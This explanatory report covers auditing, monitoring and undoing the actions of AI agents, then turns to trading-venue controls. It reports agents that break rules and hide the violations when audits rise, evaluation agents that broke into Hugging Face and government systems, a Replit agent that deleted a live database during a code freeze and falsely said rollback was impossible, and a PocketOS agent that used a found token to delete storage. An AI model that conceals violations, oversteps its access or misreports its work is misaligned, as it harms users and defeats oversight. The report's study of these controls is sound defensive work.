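| Share of runs audited | Payoff, open violation | Payoff, concealed violation | Agent's choice | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2 | 7.6 | Violate openly | 1.8% |
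| 5% | 5.5 | 7.0 | Violate and conceal | 1.0% |
| 45% | −30.5 | −1.0 | Obey | – |

When the share of runs audited rises from 2% to 5%, detected violations fall by almost half, even though the agent still breaks the rule every time. A provider that judged the policy by detected violations would wrongly think it was working. Auditing does deter this agent once it covers 40% of runs. If agents gained different amounts from breaking the rule, the same increase would stop some of them and lead others to hide their violations. Gans and Holden show that those who continue can also do more harm to outsiders.

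The 40% comes from their formula for the necessary audit rate. For each way of breaking the rule, the formula divides the agent's net gain by the chance that an audit would still detect it, then divides the largest result by the penalty. Open violation gives 10/0.9, or about 11, and concealed violation gives 8/0.2 = 40. A penalty of 100 therefore requires an audit rate of 40%, while a penalty of 1,000 requires only 4%. But if concealment reduces the chance of detection to zero, the result is infinite, and no penalty or audit rate is enough.

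Rare audits can therefore deter every agent in the model if the evidence survives concealment, agents cannot learn in advance whether they will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. Copies of the log held by other parties help preserve the evidence. Keeping the choice of whom to audit secret gets harder as the penalty grows, because agents gain the most from predicting an audit when audits are rare and the penalty is severe.

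The limit on penalties matters most when an agent cannot do its task honestly. If stopping earns nothing and getting caught only forfeits the reward, an agent loses nothing by trying to cheat. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. They apply this argument to a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence of the main violation survived, but disqualification could only take away an agent's credit for its task, and most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

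*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. An agent that cheats earns a reward of 1 unless the monitor detects it. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K. Cheating reduces the agent's payoff by k, and concealing it reduces the payoff by a further c. The agent prefers concealed to open cheating when d_O − d_K > c. On a task it cannot solve, it gives up only when d_K > 1 − c − k. If c and k are both 0.05, the monitor has to detect more than 90% of concealed cheating for the agent to give up.

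Both results are theoretical, and the larger penalty is the least certain part. A company can write 1,000 instead of 100 into a training objective, but Gans and Holden acknowledge that this does not necessarily change how the agent ranks its options. The warning about falling detection figures depends much less on whether the ranking changes, and it gives auditors a reason to plant some concealed violations of their own and measure how many they find.

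### How long a reconstruction takes

An investigation can be slow even when the logs exist. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the activity about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. It told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

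A better log might have shortened the search, but not the delay that followed. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the delay more than the breach, and OpenAI has since apologised for the delay. Another access from June, to a New South Wales government site, came to light only on 29 September. OpenAI told the state about it after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

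The quantity of records explains part of the delay. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that the review covers 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and costs more than $500,000 a day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident independently and had far less to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments, and spent roughly $400,000 on analysis by AI. By the end, OpenAI was allowing METR to process 400 million tokens, or word fragments, per minute. At that rate, reading the 50 petabytes would take nearly 60 years, assuming they were all plain text at about four bytes per token.

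Nobody would read every entry in an audit trail. An ordinary search can discard most of them first, but it needs fields to search. If every entry names the agent, the time and the website it contacted, a simple program can list all requests to Australian government addresses. When those facts appear only in a long transcript, a language model has to look for them instead, and someone has to check its results. Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that METR's team found its AI-assisted results hard to verify in the time available.

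Different people may also hold different parts of the record. According to Singh, OpenAI's security staff had noticed the agents' shared message board weeks before the breach, but the people who led a later response did not know about it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes more generally that when several agents reach a decision together, no single log contains all of the reasoning. A task number that agents pass along with every message would at least let an investigator collect the related entries from each log.

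Records that the operator doesn't control can also help. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* how outside researchers found 18,000 posts that agents had left on a public German wiki in mid-June and worked out from them that the agents had been pooling answers. Those records were available by luck, but a system with witnesses would create such records on purpose.

Reading a log earlier can matter more than storing it better. OpenAI now has a monitor that checks the reasoning its models write down. Singh reports that when the company tested the monitor on the old records, it found that the monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it was not running during the evaluations. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) treats auditing after the fact as one of three necessary practices, along with monitoring during the work and setting limits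 beforehand.

### Privacy and the duty to keep logs

A log detailed enough to assign responsibility also records details of people's lives and firms' business. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks companies to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators, and notes that useful evidence such as a browser history can be sensitive. In the warehouse, B would learn from A's log how busy A is and perhaps which customers it serves.

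Designers can limit what a witness receives. Any computer can inspect the parts of another that PeerReview checks, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping passwords and private text out of those parts. For the email service, they checked only how computers stored and passed on encrypted messages. The two firms could also choose an independent company as their witness. To protect identities, Chan and colleagues suggest having a trusted intermediary hold the names behind the identifiers and disclose them only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit. The intermediary would then become an attractive target for thieves.

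PeerReview's formula uses only the hash of an entry's content, so a company can also delete a customer's details and keep the hash without breaking the chain. However, someone can sometimes work out the deleted details from the hash. A century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all in an instant to see which one matches. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and delete that number along with the details.

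Investigators can't use logs that have been deleted, so someone has to decide how long to keep them. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping them for months. The EU's AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, to be kept for at least six months in most cases. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply them and the organisations that use them must each keep the logs they control, and authorities can demand access to a supplier's logs.

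The EU has postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Six months would have been long enough for the Australian cases, which OpenAI discovered two to four months after the event. But Article 12 does not require a hash chain or an outside witness, so a company could comply by keeping a log that only its own staff can vouch for.

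## Undoing an agent's actions by rollback and compensation

An audit trail can show that an agent charged the wrong customer, but someone still has to return the money. How hard that is depends mostly on how far the action had progressed before anyone noticed.

Suppose firm A's sales agent sells a pump for €200. The agent reserves a pump in the stock database, charges the customer's card and hands the parcel to a carrier. If the sale goes wrong, firm A may be able to abort a step, restore an earlier state or compensate the customer.

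### Aborting, restoring and compensating

While the agent is still making the reservation, the database holds the change provisionally and hides it from other programs. If something goes wrong, the database aborts, discarding the change and leaving nothing to clean up. It can no longer abort once it commits the change, making it permanent and visible. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes the same distinction for an agent's calls to outside tools. An enforcer can block a call before it takes effect outside the agent's system, but afterwards it has to reverse the effects.

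A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. If A saved the stock database at noon and the agent corrupts it at 12:30, A can restore the noon copy. But this also erases the records of valid sales made since noon, and it leaves the customer's bank account unchanged because the copy didn't include it.

Compensation offsets an action's effects without erasing the action. After a refund, for example, both the charge and the repayment stay on the customer's statement, and the card company may keep its fee. If the parcel is already on a lorry, someone also has to bring it back. Designers can include compensating actions like these in the repairs they write into an enforceable norm.

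Aborting and restoring are both forms of rollback. Many papers also use the word "rollback" for compensation, which can make a system seem more powerful than it is, because compensation doesn't always restore the original state. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight for a fee has still lost the fee.

### Sagas

A could try to make the whole sale a single database transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. But the database would then have to lock the stock record until the carrier accepted the parcel, making other buyers wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, point out that long transactions also cause deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for something the other has locked. They cite an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction uses, so doubling that number makes deadlocks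 16 times as frequent.

They propose splitting a long task into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which they call a saga. Each transaction commits as soon as it finishes, so it doesn't hold locks while the others run. Each also has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system guarantees that one of these two sequences will happen:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either every step succeeds, or the system stops after some step j and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

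In the pump sale, T₁ reserves the pump, T₂ charges the customer and T₃ ships the parcel. C₁ releases the reservation and C₂ refunds the customer. Suppose the carrier refuses the parcel because the pump contains oil, and another customer buys a pump in the meantime.

| Event | Pumps available | Customer has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | €0 |
| T₁: the agent reserves a pump | 9 | €0 |
| T₂: the agent charges the customer | 9 | €200 |
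| Another customer buys a pump | 8 | €200 |
| T₃ fails: the carrier refuses the parcel | 8 | €200 |
| C₂: the agent refunds the customer | 8 | €0 |
| C₁: the agent releases the pump | 9 | €0 |

C₁ adds one to the current number of pumps. If it restored the number from before the sale, the database would show ten pumps when A has only nine left to sell. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of airline seats, where a cancellation must subtract one reservation instead of restoring the old total, because other passengers may have booked since.

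Undoing the steps in reverse order limits the damage if the system crashes halfway through. If it crashes after refunding the customer, a pump stays reserved unnecessarily, but if it released the pump first and then crashed, someone else could buy a pump that the customer had already paid for.

The system can still compensate for a saga's steps after a crash because it logs each saga command before acting on it. When it restarts, it reads the log to find which steps still need compensation. It also needs the compensating programs, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing each one in the database before the step it would undo can commit.

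Compensation can also fail, which Microsoft warns can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the refund program has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest providing an alternative program or asking a programmer to fix the faulty one. They admit that relying on a programmer is inelegant, but the saga holds no locks during the repair, so other customers can keep buying pumps.

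Sometimes it is better to retry a failed step than to undo the earlier ones. If the carrier's office was only closed, the system can keep the reservation and the payment and try to ship again in the morning. A saga needs no compensation if every step will eventually succeed after enough attempts. Retrying won't work for the oily pump, because that carrier will refuse it every time.

### When another agent has acted on the result

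Other agents can see a saga's early steps before the whole task has succeeded. Suppose firm B runs delivery vans. Its agent sees A's paid order, books a van for the afternoon and turns down another job. If A's saga then fails, A refunds its customer, but B still has an empty van.

The definition of a saga doesn't protect B. Garcia-Molina and Salem allow one saga to read another's partial results, and they note that the system can compensate for a transaction without first compensating for a parallel one that has read its data. This is sensible for a database, whose records can remain consistent without further changes. But B booked the van only because of A's order, so it now has to cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee. A could prevent this by marking the order "provisional" until the carrier accepts the parcel. B's agent could then wait, or book the van at its own risk.

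Undoing can spread much further when agents exchange messages in both directions. Suppose A's agent and B's agent each save a checkpoint every 20 minutes, but at different times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | A's agent saves a checkpoint |
| 09:10 | B's agent saves a checkpoint |
| 09:15 | B's agent sends A's a price |
| 09:20 | A's agent saves a checkpoint |
| 09:25 | A's agent sends B's the number of parcels |
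| 09:30 | B's agent saves a checkpoint |
| 09:35 | B's agent sends A's a pickup time |
| 09:40 | A's agent saves a checkpoint |
| 09:45 | A's agent sends B's an address |
| 09:50 | A's agent crashes |

A's agent restarts from 09:40, when it had not yet sent the address. B's agent has already received the address, so the two states conflict and B's agent must return to 09:30. At 09:30, B's agent had not yet sent the pickup time, which is in A's 09:40 checkpoint, so A's agent must go back to 09:20. For the same reason, the number of parcels then forces B's agent back to 09:10, and the price forces A's agent back to 09:00. Because of this chain reaction, which engineers call the domino effect, A's agent loses 50 minutes of work to the crash and B's agent loses 40, although their latest checkpoints were only 10 and 20 minutes old.

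*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) divides recovery methods into those that use only checkpoints and those that also use a log. Agents that use only checkpoints can avoid the domino effect by coordinating their checkpoints. If A and B had both saved at 09:30, with no message in transit, they could return to that point and lose only 20 minutes of work. But B would still have to discard work because A crashed, and a rival firm running B may not agree to that.

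With a log, A's agent can restart from 09:40, process the recorded inputs again and reach the state it was in before the crash. B's agent doesn't have to go back. But language models are as hard to replay for recovery as they are for an audit, so A's agent might send a different address on the second run.

Neither method helps if the customer received a confirmation email at 09:47, because nobody can undo the customer's reading of it. The only option is to hold such messages until there is no chance that the system will have to return to a point before it sent them. The "undo" button in some email programs works in a similar way, by holding a message for a few seconds before sending it. The delay matters little for an email, but it could be too long for an agent bidding in a fast auction.

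### Restoring a language-model agent

Researchers have built few ways to undo what language-model agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and other information between tasks. Only 27, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the works from before 2025 had one, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

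The 27 works also cover three abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is the rarest. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it required, after an agent's stored information was corrupted. Their collection does not include every relevant work, and some of it is benchmarks and background theory, which would not be expected to contain a rollback mechanism. It is better evidence of what researchers study than of what commercial products can do.

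Restoring an agent involves both its own context and the state of the environment it works in. If A restores the stock database but not the agent's context, the agent will act as if its reservation still exists. If A restores only the context, the agent may reserve a second pump. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together. The system also keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts, because an agent with no record of its mistake might well repeat it.

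A restored agent can also cause new harm by repeating an action. Suppose it charged the customer €200 just after the checkpoint. Once restored, it writes the payment request again in slightly different words. The payment company can recognise an exact copy as a repeat, but it may treat the reworded request as another purchase and charge €200 more. Ding and colleagues describe a system that prevents this by recording irreversible effects and giving the restored agent the recorded result, so that it doesn't send the request again.

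Old permissions cause a similar problem. If, at ten o'clock, a manager withdraws the agent's right to issue refunds, rolling back to a nine o'clock checkpoint should not restore that right. In *Agent libOS*, a system for running such agents (Zhang, 2026), withdrawals made after a checkpoint override the checkpoint's contents.

Zhang also deals with lost replies. If the system crashes after sending a payment request but before receiving an answer, the customer may or may not have paid. Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown and does not send the request again. If the payment company offers a way to look up receipts, the system can use it to check. Zhang does not claim that Agent libOS can undo irreversible effects.

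### Two systems that compensate for failed tasks

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. Language models draft the itinerary, and the system then books a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation. The system also stores a graph of which bookings depend on which others, so if the train is full, it can identify which bookings to cancel and plan that part of the trip again. The new plan has to fit within $5,000 minus any cancellation fees.

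Chang and Geng tested the idea in March 2025 on four planning problems, including one about getting guests to a wedding. A driver called Pat leaves the airport at 12:50 for a 40-minute drive to the venue. At 13:00, an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. The remaining 30 minutes of Pat's drive become 90, so Pat should arrive at 14:30. The model DeepSeek R1 produced a plan in which Pat set out for the airport at 13:05, although Pat had already been there at 12:40. Recovery software therefore needs a record of events that no new plan can change.

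The experiments compare individual schedules and do not report success rates, so they can't show how often SagaLLM recovers. They also use plans that are not carried out, so cancelling an errand has no consequences.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. RAC leaves the planning to the agent and adds ordinary software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards and compensates for each completed call. It then sends the agent a record of what it has done, so the agent can continue from an accurate account.

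To cancel a flight, RAC needs the booking reference and the name of the tool that reverses "book flight", which is "cancel flight". A developer can specify both, or a tool's maker can name the reversing tool in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC queries a language model, as it did in most of the tests.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and the same agent given written instructions for recovering from failures. When the task description mentioned the possible failures, almost every system succeeded, including the plain agent. SagaLLM used far more tokens and time than RAC. On one task, it used 250,000 tokens and took 646 seconds, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds.

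The more useful tests involved unexpected failures. In one, machines broke down temporarily, and the agent could finish the job by trying again. In another, they broke down permanently. In the third, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the last booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. Each system had three attempts at each task, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the more capable GPT-5.4.

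| Task and model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Group booking, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Temporary breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
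| Group booking, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC succeeded in eight of nine attempts with Gemini, while the agent with recovery instructions succeeded in three. Both succeeded in six with GPT-5.4. Only the group booking task clearly requires undoing completed steps, and every system failed it with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. Perera and colleagues attribute such failures to the model's hallucinations. The results support RAC as an aid to a weaker model, but they don't show that it makes compensation reliable.

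The comparison has other weaknesses. RAC's developers ran it themselves, and they had to repair SagaLLM's published code after getting no reply from its developers. Each task was attempted only three times, and for one of the easier tasks the paper reports RAC's result as three out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

In a separate customer service test on telecom problems, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but handing the customer over to a person also counted as success. SagaLLM finished only 2% of the tasks itself, while RAC finished 99%.

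A system can also compensate far more often than it needs to. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the permanent-breakdown task, it replanned the job ten times and used five million tokens before giving up. By then it had made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could have incurred a cancellation fee in a real business.

### Deciding in advance what can be undone

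If RAC finds no way to reverse a tool's effects, it treats the tool as having no effects that need reversing. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text on a screen. The printing doesn't need to be reversed, and an error message every time would be a nuisance. But if a tool had emailed a customer's address to a stranger, RAC would skip that action too, and could still report that the rollback had finished.

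Tallam proposes classifying each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable before an agent may use it. In the pump sale, releasing a reservation is compensable, a refund is partially compensable if the card company keeps a €3 fee, and an email is non-compensable. An agent would need explicit authorisation for any non-compensable action. This is a safer default than RAC's, but someone has to classify every tool, and harmless tools will need permission until they are classified.

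*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would give the job to an organisation's governance body, which would keep the classification in a versioned table. Every tool with a reversible effect would need a compensating action, named in the agent's official description. An automatic circuit breaker could then reverse the effect without waiting for a person to handle a support request.

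A classification also helps designers choose the order of steps. A's agent ships the parcel last because shipping is the hardest step to undo. If the agent shipped first and the card payment then failed, A would have to recover a pump from someone who hadn't paid for it.

The class of an action can change over time. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday and non-refundable afterwards, so a fixed label on the tool "book hotel" would be wrong either before or after the deadline. The enforcer should check the terms of each booking before it lets the agent continue.

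Tallam has not shown that such rollbacks work in practice. The architecture's test implementation covers the component that makes policy decisions, and Tallam acknowledges that the gap between the design and current systems is largest for rollback. Saving an agent's full context before every action takes time and storage, and reversing one agent's actions is difficult when other agents are changing the same data.

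### Replit and PocketOS

Two incidents with coding agents show why backups need protection from the agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and running software. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

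The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because someone who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand. A restore function should therefore have its own button and list of available checkpoints, so that the user doesn't have to rely on what the agent says. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

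PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a worse problem in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with login details during routine work. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so a single command deleted both in nine seconds.

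PocketOS's newest remaining backup was three months old, so its staff began reconstructing customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Within days, Railway restored the missing data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company keeps disaster backups in addition to those that customers control. The final loss was much smaller than the first reports suggested, although car-rental firms had to serve customers without up-to-date records in the meantime.

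The data survived because neither PocketOS nor its agent could delete every copy. Cooper also said that Railway had changed the deletion command to take effect only after a delay. An agent can still request a deletion by mistake, but a person now has time to abort it.

### Who may order a reversal

Lemkin could restore the Replit database without asking anyone because it was Lemkin's own. In a shared system, one party's reversal can destroy another's work. Suppose A and B both use the warehouse's stock database, and A wants to restore the noon copy because its agent made errors at 12:30. This would also erase every change B had made since noon. It makes sense to let A compensate for its own agent's actions, but to require the consent of B or a decision by the warehouse owner before anyone restores the whole database.

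The firms could avoid giving B a veto by agreeing beforehand on the conditions for a reversal. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules. Banks already act as this kind of third party when they void fraudulent payments, and exchanges have rules for cancelling some mistaken trades.

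Agents should have narrower rollback powers. An agent that can restore any checkpoint could do something forbidden and then erase the evidence, so the audit trail must be stored outside the part of the system that a rollback changes. The trail must also record each rollback and the name of whoever ordered it.

Parties also need to know when a result is final. If A can reverse a sale at any time, B can never safely send the van. A deadline for reversals solves this, but it should reflect how long people take to notice a mistake. A five-minute limit would protect B, but it would be useless to a customer who checks bank statements once a month.

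### The DAO fork

In 2016, Ethereum's users had to decide whether to reverse the effects of an attack, with no agreed procedure for doing so. The DAO, an investment fund run as a smart contract, had raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. On 17 June, an attacker began to drain it. The contract paid out an investor's ether before reducing their balance, so the attacker's program could request another payment before the first had finished. By repeating this, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

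The code had allowed every payment, and the DAO's terms gave the code priority over any description of it. Someone claiming to be the attacker therefore argued in an open letter that taking the ether was legitimate. Many users found this absurd, because the payments exploited a programming error that no investor had meant to accept. Others replied that a ledger was of little use if its participants could cancel any transaction the majority disliked.

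The contract's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a reversal. In an informal poll weighted by how much ether each voter held, about 87% of the vote supported a reversal, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to software that moved the DAO's ether, including the stolen part, into a new contract. Investors could then exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether.

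This was closer to compensation than to rolling back the ledger, although people often describe it as a rollback. Restoring the ledger to its state on 17 June would have cancelled five weeks of unrelated payments. The new software kept those payments and made one transfer that the old rules did not permit.

A minority refused to install the new software and continued the original ledger, which they called Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the stolen coins there. No court or company could order everyone to accept the reversal, so it took effect only among those who chose the new software. The warehouse owner could impose a reversal on A and B much more easily, but A and B would have to trust the owner not to misuse that power.

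### When undoing is too easy

Chan and colleagues warn that reversals can create moral hazard. If someone else pays to undo an agent's mistakes, its developer has less reason to prevent them and its user has less reason to supervise it. They suggest requiring users to pay an insurance premium or part of the cost of each reversal.

Suppose an agent makes a wrong purchase in 1% of cases, and reversing one costs €200. A check that costs €1 per purchase would reduce the error rate to 0.1%. This would save 0.9% of €200, or €1.80 per purchase, which is more than the check costs. But if the shops pay the whole cost of reversals, the agent's owner saves €1 per purchase by skipping the check. The owner saves money by using the check only if each reversal costs the owner more than €1 ÷ 0.009, or about €111.

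Charging the owner the full €200 would also work, but high charges can discourage people from reporting mistakes. An owner who had to pay €200 to reverse a €50 purchase would probably not reverse it. Leaving a mistake uncorrected may be reasonable for an unwanted book but not for a medicine sent to the wrong patient, so a system could waive the charge when a mistake is dangerous and the owner reports it promptly.

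Merchants also have reasons to resist reversals. Chan and colleagues note that demand may be hard to predict if the number of cancelled orders varies widely. They add that governments can step in when the benefits outweigh such drawbacks, as the United States did by giving consumers a legal right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

Free cancellation also encourages deliberate overbooking. A's agent could reserve ten of B's vans every morning, use the one that suits it best and release the other nine at noon. This would break no rule, but B would have turned away customers for those nine vans. A cancellation fee that starts at zero and rises after the first few minutes would discourage this without penalising an agent that corrects an error at once.

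## How trading venues use limits, records and trade cancellation

Stock exchanges let nearly all trades stand, though they could let traders cancel their mistakes for a fee. They and their regulators rely mainly on limits that apply before a trade and on records that let investigators reconstruct it afterwards. Programs owned by rival firms have traded under such rules for years, and official investigators have described in detail what happened when the rules failed.

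### One order through a US exchange

Suppose an investment fund's program decides to buy 1,000 shares at about $40 each. The fund isn't a member of the exchange, so the program sends the order to a broker, who passes it on. Five sets of rules can affect the order.

| Rule | What it does | What people still decide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) | The broker's software rejects orders above set limits | The broker's staff choose the limits | In force since 2011 |
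| Price bands | Exchanges refuse trades too far from the recent average price | Almost nothing during trading | Permanent since 2019 |
| Market-wide halts | All US stock trading stops after a large fall | Almost nothing during trading | Permanent since 2022 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | A central database records each order's history | Investigators judge what the records show | Running, but its regulator has proposed taking it over |
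| Erroneous-trade rules | Exchanges cancel trades at clearly wrong prices | Exchange officials rule on requests | Narrowed in 2022 |

In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, adopted the market access rule. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. Under the rule, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's system must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

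If a fund has used $980,000 of its $1 million credit limit, the broker's software rejects a $40,000 order. If the fund's trading program mistakenly requests 100,000 shares instead of 1,000, a limit on order size should catch the error. These checks are regimentation, but the rule that requires them contains no figures. It calls for "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, so people must still judge whether a broker has complied. FINRA is the industry body that supervises US brokers. The 2026 findings in its *Market Access Rule* list brokers with unreasonable capital limits and brokers that exclude some types of order from their price checks.

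### Price bands and halts

Once the order reaches an exchange, it can trade only within a price band. Software calculates the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and for most large companies the band extends 5% either side of it. If the average is $40, no exchange may carry out a trade below $38 or above $42. For most smaller companies, the band extends 10% either side. It is wider for stocks priced at $3 or less, and it often doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

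Trading can continue at the edge of the band. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and nobody is buying, the market has 15 seconds to clear those offers. If it doesn't, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading everywhere for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction. The band follows the average, so a stock can lose 30% in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough.

Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If it falls 7% from the previous day's close, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

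Price bands and trading halts restrict prices, but a faulty program can lose a lot of money without moving any price very far. Only the broker's limits restrict how much one firm can buy.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail also records the history of the fund's order. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Each report has an identifier, and software links the identifiers into a chain with a single number. An investigator can follow the order even if the broker splits it among several exchanges.

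Regulators still use an older system that contains only completed trades. They can't detect spoofing with it, because a spoofer places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they execute. The Consolidated Audit Trail includes the cancelled orders, but regulators must still judge whether the trader meant to mislead anyone.

The database no longer holds customers' names, addresses or years of birth. It gives each customer a code, and a regulator that needs the name must request it from the broker. This makes attribution slower, but a thief who copied the database would learn much less. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for software agents, with an intermediary holding the names.

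The system was planned to handle 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC approved further savings in March, partly by reducing how much data the system must retain.

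Who should run and pay for the database is still in dispute. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations are jointly responsible for it, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out its funding arrangement. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed running the database itself with money from Congress, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as now. The proposal is open for public comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing rule still applies.

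The SEC's proposal would make one body responsible for the costs, but the exchanges would depend on the SEC for access to data they use to supervise their members. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Nasdaq and Cboe, which run several exchanges, have asked for equal access.

### Kill switches and clocks in the European Union

The EU also requires firms that offer direct access to a trading venue to keep their customers within preset trading and credit thresholds, according to Markets Media's *Market Access Rule the Critical Test for Compliance*.

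EU rules are more explicit about emergencies. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that staff know what to switch off. Trading venues need their own kill switch for members' orders. The American market access rule does not specifically require a kill switch, although US exchanges offer them.

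A kill switch stops further trades but leaves completed ones in place. If a person has to press it, the firm depends on that person to recognise the problem and act within seconds.

The EU's clock requirements are much stricter too. High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, and most other automated traders within one millisecond. American brokers are allowed a difference of 50 milliseconds for automated orders, a limit the SEC's November proposal would keep.

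The difference affects what investigators can prove from an audit trail. If one American broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their records can show two events in the wrong order even if they happened almost 100 milliseconds apart. An investigator might conclude that program A reacted to program B when B had reacted to A. The clocks of two high-frequency traders in the EU can't differ by more than 0.2 milliseconds.

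### The crash of 6 May 2010

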